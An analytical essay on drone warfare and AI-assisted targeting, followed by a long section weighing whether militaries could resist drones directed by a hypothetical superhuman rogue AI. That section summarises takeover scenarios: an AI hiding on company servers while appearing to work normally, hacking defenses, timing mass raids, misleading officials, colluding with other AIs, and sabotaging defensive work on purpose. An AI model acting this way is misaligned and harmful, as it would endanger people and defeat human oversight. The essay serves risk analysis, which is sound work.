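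Interceptors that home in on their own should help most against jet-powered Shaheds. When an interceptor and a Shahed close head-on at a combined 900 km/h, a pilot who first sees the Shahed 500 meters away has two seconds to steer, and the drones close about 60 meters during a quarter-second reaction. Software can correct the course many times a second. The Merops and Octopus both have automatic guidance, but pilots still steered most interceptors in 2026, and Russia found that random turns could confuse the Merops.

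Self-homing would also reduce the number of pilots needed. Suppose an interceptor flight takes five minutes and a raid stays within reach for ten minutes. Each pilot gets two attempts, so 200 attempts require 100 pilots. If one person could launch and supervise five interceptors at once, 20 people would be enough.

### AI in planning a campaign

The United States has used AI to find targets and prepare strikes on a much larger scale than anyone has used drone swarms. Its Maven system analyzes satellite images and combines them with other data. James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College writes in Small Wars Journal that Maven made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster. He says this made possible 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The strikes also required enough aircraft, missiles and bombs, so faster planning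 explains only part of that number.

Human review can become superficial at this pace. Israel's Lavender system flagged about 37,000 potential targets in Gaza, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each, according to Vision of Humanity. At that rate, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. According to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute research cited by Molfar, people tend to trust automated recommendations too much, especially when they have little time to check them.

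Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy does not make up for bad intelligence and can speed up its consequences. Even a drone with perfect guidance will miss a target that has already moved. People planned Spider's Web, including the smuggling and deception, which mattered more than the drones' software.

### The work and limits that remain

| Function | What people still do | Limits in software | Other limits |
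|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | Usually choose it | Decoys; civilian vehicles | Cameras in darkness and fog |
| Navigating | Choose the destination and load the images | Ground that has changed | Cloud; old images |
| Coordinating drones | Set the mission, supervise, usually confirm targets | Reacting to losses and surprises | Radio links; large-scale combat testing |
| Planning a campaign | Set aims and approve strikes | Errors in judging intelligence | Missing intelligence; supply of weapons |
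| Defending | Place and load weapons, steer most interceptors, authorize fire | Friend or foe; maneuvering targets | Radar, range and ammunition |

Piloting skill is becoming less of a limit on drone attacks. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that an autonomous drone beat three former human world champions in a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Racing around a marked course is easier than finding a camouflaged vehicle. But copying software takes minutes, while Hezbollah needs about two months to train a pilot.

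Better software cannot make a battery last much longer or a warhead more powerful. The V2U carries 2.9 kilograms of explosive munition, which is too little to destroy a bridge however accurately it lands. An army could update the software on its existing drones overnight, but it would need parts to build more. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity, and has tightened export controls on rare earths since 2025.

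## Whether human militaries could blunt drone mass directed by a superhuman AI

People planned every raid described so far, and most attackers needed months or years to field a new kind of drone in large numbers. A superhuman AI, meaning one that plans, designs and coordinates better than any human organization, is hypothetical, so any forecast depends on assumptions, especially about what the AI already controls when the fighting starts.

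### What the AI controls at the start

Three published scenarios begin very differently. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), supposes that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, April 2025), a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at the American research organization RAND in which participants played senior US officials facing rogue AI agents.

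| Scenario | What the AI controls | Drones and factories | Warning | Trustworthy AI on the human side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Agents throughout the world's networks; some robots, drones and utilities | What it takes over | A cyberattack, then about a week before anyone knows the cause | Unclear; participants hoped for help from AI companies |
| Karnofsky | Servers and property, often through human helpers | Few at first, then its own | Some signs, easy to misread | None, if all AIs coordinate |
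| AI 2027, darker ending | Governments' advice, then industry and weapons | A million new robots a month by the end of 2028 | Early warnings that leaders dismiss | None |

If one in ten of those million robots were a long-range attack drone, the AI could launch 100,000 a month, 13 times as many as Russia launched in May 2026. At the 24 percent success rate that Syrskyi's figures imply, destroying them all would take about 417,000 interceptor drones a month. Zelensky estimates that Ukraine's factories could make about 60,000. The other 357,000 would cost about $1.1 billion a month at $3,000 each, which rich countries could afford, but they couldn't build the factories or train the pilots after the raids had started.

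An AI without factories would have to steal or buy its drones. Ukraine stopped 95 percent of 1,428 drones in one day, so a few thousand stolen drones would probably not defeat a prepared military by themselves.

### The case that defenses would fail

Karnofsky doesn't think the AIs would need superhuman abilities to win. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could study every failed raid within hours and immediately begin redesigning the drones. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), a report by the American think tank SCSP, treats the speed of adaptation as the decisive advantage in modern war.

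Thinking faster does not speed up everything, though. AI 2027 describes 300,000 copies of an AI that work at about 50 times human speed and together do as much thinking as 15 million people. They speed up AI research only about 50 times, because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Drone designers also have to wait for flight tests, tools and parts.

An AI could coordinate its raids better than Russia has. Suppose ten cities each have 200 interceptors, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target. If 100 drones attack each city, the defenders can fire two interceptors at each drone, and about 90 of the 1,000 drones get through. If all 1,000 attack one city at the same time, about 860 get through, because the interceptors at the other nine are out of range. Russia has concentrated raids on Kyiv, but its launch sites limit how many drones it can send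 at once.

Cyberattacks could weaken the defense before the drones arrive. Karnofsky imagines AIs infiltrating computer systems so thoroughly that they can disable or control most other people's equipment. In the earlier example of 200 interceptors against 100 drones, losing the shared radar picture could raise the number of drones that get through from 9 to about 25. If hackers also disable half the interceptors, about 50 get through.

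The AI could also choose when to attack. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid small, hopeless attacks and wait until they see a chance to win together. Russia's raids grew over several years, and Ukraine learned from each one. If an AI kept its drones in storage until it had enough, the defenders would have no earlier raids to learn from.

### Biological weapons first, drones second

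In AI 2027, drones play only a small part in the killing. The American AI persuades US commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries put AI in charge of more of their forces, and by 2029 they have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. The two AIs then agree on a common successor, which releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030. Most people die within hours, and drones kill survivors such as people in bunkers.

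The human militaries therefore never get to test their drone defenses. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar transfer of control, in which governments gradually hand control of drone fleets to AI because it commands large groups better than people do. If that happens, a high interception rate in earlier wars would not predict the outcome, because the attacking AI would also control the interceptors.

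Production rates may also explain why drones would come second. If each robot in the scenario could kill one person, building a million a month would take almost 670 years to produce enough to kill 8 billion people. If production doubled every year, it would take about nine. Large explosive drones have so far killed far fewer than one person each. In May 2026, 634 drones got through Ukraine's defenses, and drones and missiles together killed at least 274 civilians. Drones built to hunt people could kill many more, particularly if nobody had shelter. An AI could also defeat a military without killing everyone.

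Kokotajlo has since said that real events would probably be less tidy, and that he could imagine "a messy war" instead of a clean biological strike (Kokotajlo 2025, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). Drone defenses would matter much more in such a war, although he still thinks humanity's prospects would be grim.

### The case that defenses could hold

The main reply to AI 2027 is *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings. He mentions drones only briefly. He thinks insect-sized killer drones could not bring a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how to defend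 against them than against disease.

Buterin names three preconditions:

- Local authorities control physical security, including drone defense, and the hostile AI does not control all of them.
- The AI cannot hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
- It has not persuaded people that they don't need defenses.

The risk that an attack would partly fail could also deter an AI that already has a strong position, because it would have a lot to lose. Deterring such an AI would require less of the defenders than winning the war. But deterrence would work less well on an AI that expected people to shut it down soon.

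Some of the necessary software is in development. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a program in simulation to decide which drones in a swarm to stop first. The program has to divide several weapons among targets of different value, a task that overwhelms human crews in a large raid. However, a simulated swarm is easier to predict than an intelligent enemy.

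Kokotajlo accepts that an equally capable, friendly AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but he doubts that such an AI would exist. He writes that a six-month lead for the hostile AI would probably be too much to overcome, and that competition might leave every leading company with an untrustworthy AI. Abram Demski adds that if AIs design the defensive technology and the best AIs are allied against people, they can deliberately do the work badly.

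Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lead seems manageable, because building physical infrastructure takes years. Davidson may be right about a six-month lead in design, which is little use to an AI without factories, and Kokotajlo may be right about the same lead in finished drones, which could decide a war.

Having several competing AI companies would help only if at least one had a trustworthy AI. Lukas Finnveden warned in the same discussion that several hostile AIs would probably cooperate against people and divide what they won. Another commenter thought one of the AIs might get a better deal by joining the humans, but Thane Ruthenis doubted that people could enforce such a deal. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals trail the leading company by only a month, which the group considers closer to the actual AI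 race at the start of 2026.

### Range, payload and fuel

Better software does not remove the limits on what a drone can carry. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so the same aircraft needs about 11 times as much energy to cover a kilometer at 600 km/h as at 180 km/h. A slimmer shape or thinner air reduces the difference, but a fast drone still has to either accept a shorter range or carry more fuel and less explosive. Insect-sized drones have room for only a tiny battery, and a strong wind can carry them away, so something larger would have to bring them close to their targets.

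These limits protect people less if the AI has enough factories. Suppose it launches 100,000 Shahed-sized drones a month, each with a 50-kilogram warhead, and 20 percent get through. They would deliver 1,000 tonnes of explosives a month, about 17 times what Welsch estimates got past Ukraine's defenses in May 2026, including missile warheads. Split equally among 20 countries, that would be 50 tonnes each, slightly less than Ukraine received. The whole world would therefore be much harder to overwhelm than one country, unless the AI could attack countries one at a time.

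### Numbers, quality and hiding

RAND has also studied how AI might change wars between human armies. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026) recommends that the US military use AI to exploit mass, deception, local decision-making and secure computer systems.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example from the report in which 300 robotic fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, lose to 950 cheap drones. Lanchester's law measures a force's strength as lethality times the square of its numbers, which gives the fighters 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. Humans with three times as many drones as the AI could therefore offset a ninefold advantage in the lethality of its designs.

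However, the law assumes that both sides can hit each other, so greater numbers make up for lower quality only if the weapons can reach their targets. Doubling the number of interceptors does not help if they are all too slow to catch a drone that has already passed.

According to ScienceBlog, the report also argues that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it doesn't have. Combining data from many sensors is mathematically hard enough that more computing power cannot guarantee a quick answer. These limits offer only weak protection to anyone hiding, because the AI may need only a good guess, which it can check by sending a cheap drone.

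Deception would still make the AI's attacks less efficient. War on the Rocks describes "fog of war machines," automated planners that would flood an enemy's sensors with misleading data. An army could use one to plan how to move its radars and interceptor crews among convincing decoys. The AI could use the same methods to hide its launch sites, and would probably be better at it.

### Attacking the factories and servers

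An AI needs servers and electricity, and its drones need factories, so human forces could target these. Karnofsky treats this as a serious problem for the AIs, because if people understood the threat while most of the servers were in a few places, they could attack those places or shut them down. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters" with protected servers and factories. Human allies might buy the property for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do normal work. The AIs could also split up among many sites or go underground.

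Hiding drone production would be much harder than hiding software. A Shahed-136 weighs about 200 kilograms, so making 100,000 a month would mean moving 20,000 tonnes of drones, or about 1,000 truckloads. An AI could divide the work among small workshops, but that would require more deliveries between them. It could also work openly, as in AI 2027, where governments and investors help build the factories because they think the AI is on their side.

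In AI 2027, American officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters and ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters. Neither measure saves them, because a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect AI.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three more extreme responses to an AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which would damage electronics over a wide area; a global internet shutdown; and specialized AI tools built to fight the rogue one. The first two could hurt the defenders more than the drones. The explosion's electromagnetic pulse could destroy radars and interceptors along with servers. An internet shutdown could cut off warnings to civilians and gun crews while drones with onboard guidance kept flying.

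Governments would also have to know whom to attack. RAND ran its exercise four times, and Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the scenario, they learned who was responsible after about a week. An AI that could launch 100,000 drones a month could launch about 23,000 in that time.

Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence of how dangerous a real one would be, because the scenario told them how widely it had already spread. Their complaint that the United States lacked a plan is more informative. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for containing such an AI, also finds very little research on what to do after an AI escapes human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of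 Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends preparing emergency procedures in advance.

### How the balance could change as swarms grow

The model at the start of these comparisons gives the attacker an advantage as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this may eventually reverse for drones. They call the reversal OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive scaling, and give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

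- Local defense superiority means that if the defender covers a route as fully as possible, almost nothing gets through on it.
- Defensive saturation means that a large enough defender can cover every route that fully.
- Gap exploitation means that a smaller defender will probably leave at least one route weak enough for the attacker to use.
- Aggregative success means that the attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, but achieves something if it succeeds on even one.

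Their formula for a ground invasion shows how this works, and we can apply the same numbers to a hypothetical drone battle. Suppose a city has ten approaches, and at most 1,000 drones can use each one at a time without getting in each other's way. Each defending drone can stop two attacking drones. The defender doesn't know which approaches the attacker will choose and can't move its drones in time to respond, so it divides them equally among all ten.

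| Drones on each side | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 0 |

If both sides add drones equally, the attacker benefits at first, but the defender benefits once the attacker can't fit more drones on one approach. Suppose an approach has room for 1,000 attackers, and the defender splits its drones evenly among ten approaches, with each drone able to stop two attackers. With 1,000 drones on each side, the attacker can send all of them along one approach, where 100 defenders stop 200 and the other 800 get through. With 5,000 on each side, every approach has 500 defenders, enough to stop all 1,000 attackers that fit there.

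Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect this reversal for missiles. A defender would need to surround its target with a virtual wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way and might hit friendly forces. A wall of drones is more plausible because drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn. They still call it "far from certain," and say it matters less if defenders rely mainly on guns or other weapons.

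Today's interceptors do not meet the condition for local defense superiority in this example. If each one stopped 0.24 attackers on average, as Ukraine's did in early 2026, 1,000 defenders on an approach would let 760 of 1,000 attackers through. To stop them all, each defender would have to stop at least one attacker on average. Reusable interceptors that fire several shots might do this. Ukraine compensates by attacking the same drones repeatedly over hundreds of kilometers, which the single-round formula leaves out.

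A similar pattern may apply to hacking. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, an attacker benefits from flaws that the defender has not found. Suppose a command network has 100 flaws and the two sides search independently. If each finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls back to 9 if each finds 90. Buterin expects cybersecurity to favor defenders in the end, if they can also use AI to find flaws. An AI that attacked early, while only it could find flaws at a superhuman level, would face a much weaker defender.

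### When only one side has the new weapons

*Drone Wars Endgame*, an online essay last updated in December 2025, describes a hypothetical army made up entirely of autonomous flying drones that would destroy a conventional force for a fraction of the cost. If two such armies fought, the defender would have the advantage because its drones could fire from tunnels and cover, while the attacker would have to fly in fuel and ammunition. But this holds only if the two sides are "somewhat matched," and the essay warns of a dangerous period while armies are still catching up.

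A superhuman AI would also depend on supply to hold territory, because short-range drones need a steady flow of batteries and weapons. But it could do enormous damage with long-range raids without holding any territory.

The essay's predictions have been mixed. It said drones carrying rifles and missiles would be important, but the update says that rifle drones had not become common and that missile-carrying drones looked less useful. Its author was also surprised by how long fiber-optic drones and road nets had lasted. These errors are a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of a war with an AI, whichever side they favor.

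### How much faster redesign would add

Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of jet-powered Shaheds in September 2026 and at least 80 percent by early December, so the number getting through fell from about 450 of every 1,000 to 200 or fewer. An attacker that introduced another new design before the defenders recovered could keep the number closer to 450. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* makes a related point about human adversaries, warning that faster development would leave US forces with "shrinking windows of superiority."

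Suppose each new drone design lowers the interception rate to 55 percent, and the defenders then raise it steadily back to 80 percent over three months. The table shows the average interception rate for different speeds of redesign.

| New design every | Average leakers per 1,000 drones |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 231 |
| 6 months | 263 |
| 3 months | 325 |
| 1 month | 408 |

Changing designs every month instead of every year lets about 77 percent more drones through. Doubling the number of drones would let 100 percent more through, even if the interception rate stayed the same. In this example, an AI would gain more from a second set of factories than from redesigning its drones 12 times as often.

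Frequent redesign can also reduce production. If every change stopped production for a week, monthly changes would yield about 314 leakers for every 1,000 drones the factories could have made without stopping. Changes every three months would yield almost as many, about 300, with a third of the redesign work.

The calculation leaves out a lot. A superhuman designer might find a change that lowers the interception rate far below 55 percent, or run out of changes worth making. It could also send several designs at once. The defenders might recover faster with AI of their own, or prepare for a design before it appeared. The calculation also counts leakers without accounting for what they hit. Nets and shelters would keep working against many new designs, but a smarter attacker would waste fewer drones on unimportant targets.

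### Where the two sides disagree

One disagreement is over how quickly an AI could turn a new design into thousands of drones. Russia changed antennas within months but needed 30 months to bring jet-powered Shaheds into wide use. Once its factories were ready, launches rose about sevenfold in two months. The war therefore supports Davidson's point about slow physical construction if the AI starts without factories, but gives little reason to expect a long delay if the AI already has them.

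Defenders have often failed to use the time they had. In the discussion Kokotajlo started, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people rarely build defensive tools before the first disaster. Israel's slow preparation for fiber-optic drones fits that view. Ukraine did scale up its interceptors during a war, but only after years of raids.

The sides also disagree about whether command networks would survive. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* cites a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligent AI. The recent wars can hardly settle this, because the attackers damaged air defenses mainly with explosives, as Iran did to American radars, rather than by taking over the defenders' computers.

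Evidence from recent wars mostly suggests that attacking factories and launch sites does not stop drone attacks. Ukraine's strikes on Russian launch sites had achieved little by December 2026, and Iran kept launching drones while American and Israeli aircraft bombed it. A worldwide coalition would have many more weapons than Ukraine. It might also find an AI's datacenters easier to disable than a truck-mounted drone launcher, but drones already in storage could still fly.

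Ukraine's recovery in early 2026 is some evidence that larger defenses can catch up with larger raids. But Ukraine was defending against a familiar drone, and far more drones were still getting through than in February 2025. Nobody has yet built the wall of defending drones that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

The deepest disagreement is over whether people would have AI they could trust, and the wars provide almost no evidence on this. Ukraine's guidance software sometimes fails, and Patriot crews have relied on automatic modes that made mistakes, but none of these systems deliberately helped the enemy. If Kokotajlo is right that the best AIs could all be hostile, giving them control of interceptors would weaken the defense, no matter how many drones they stopped in tests.
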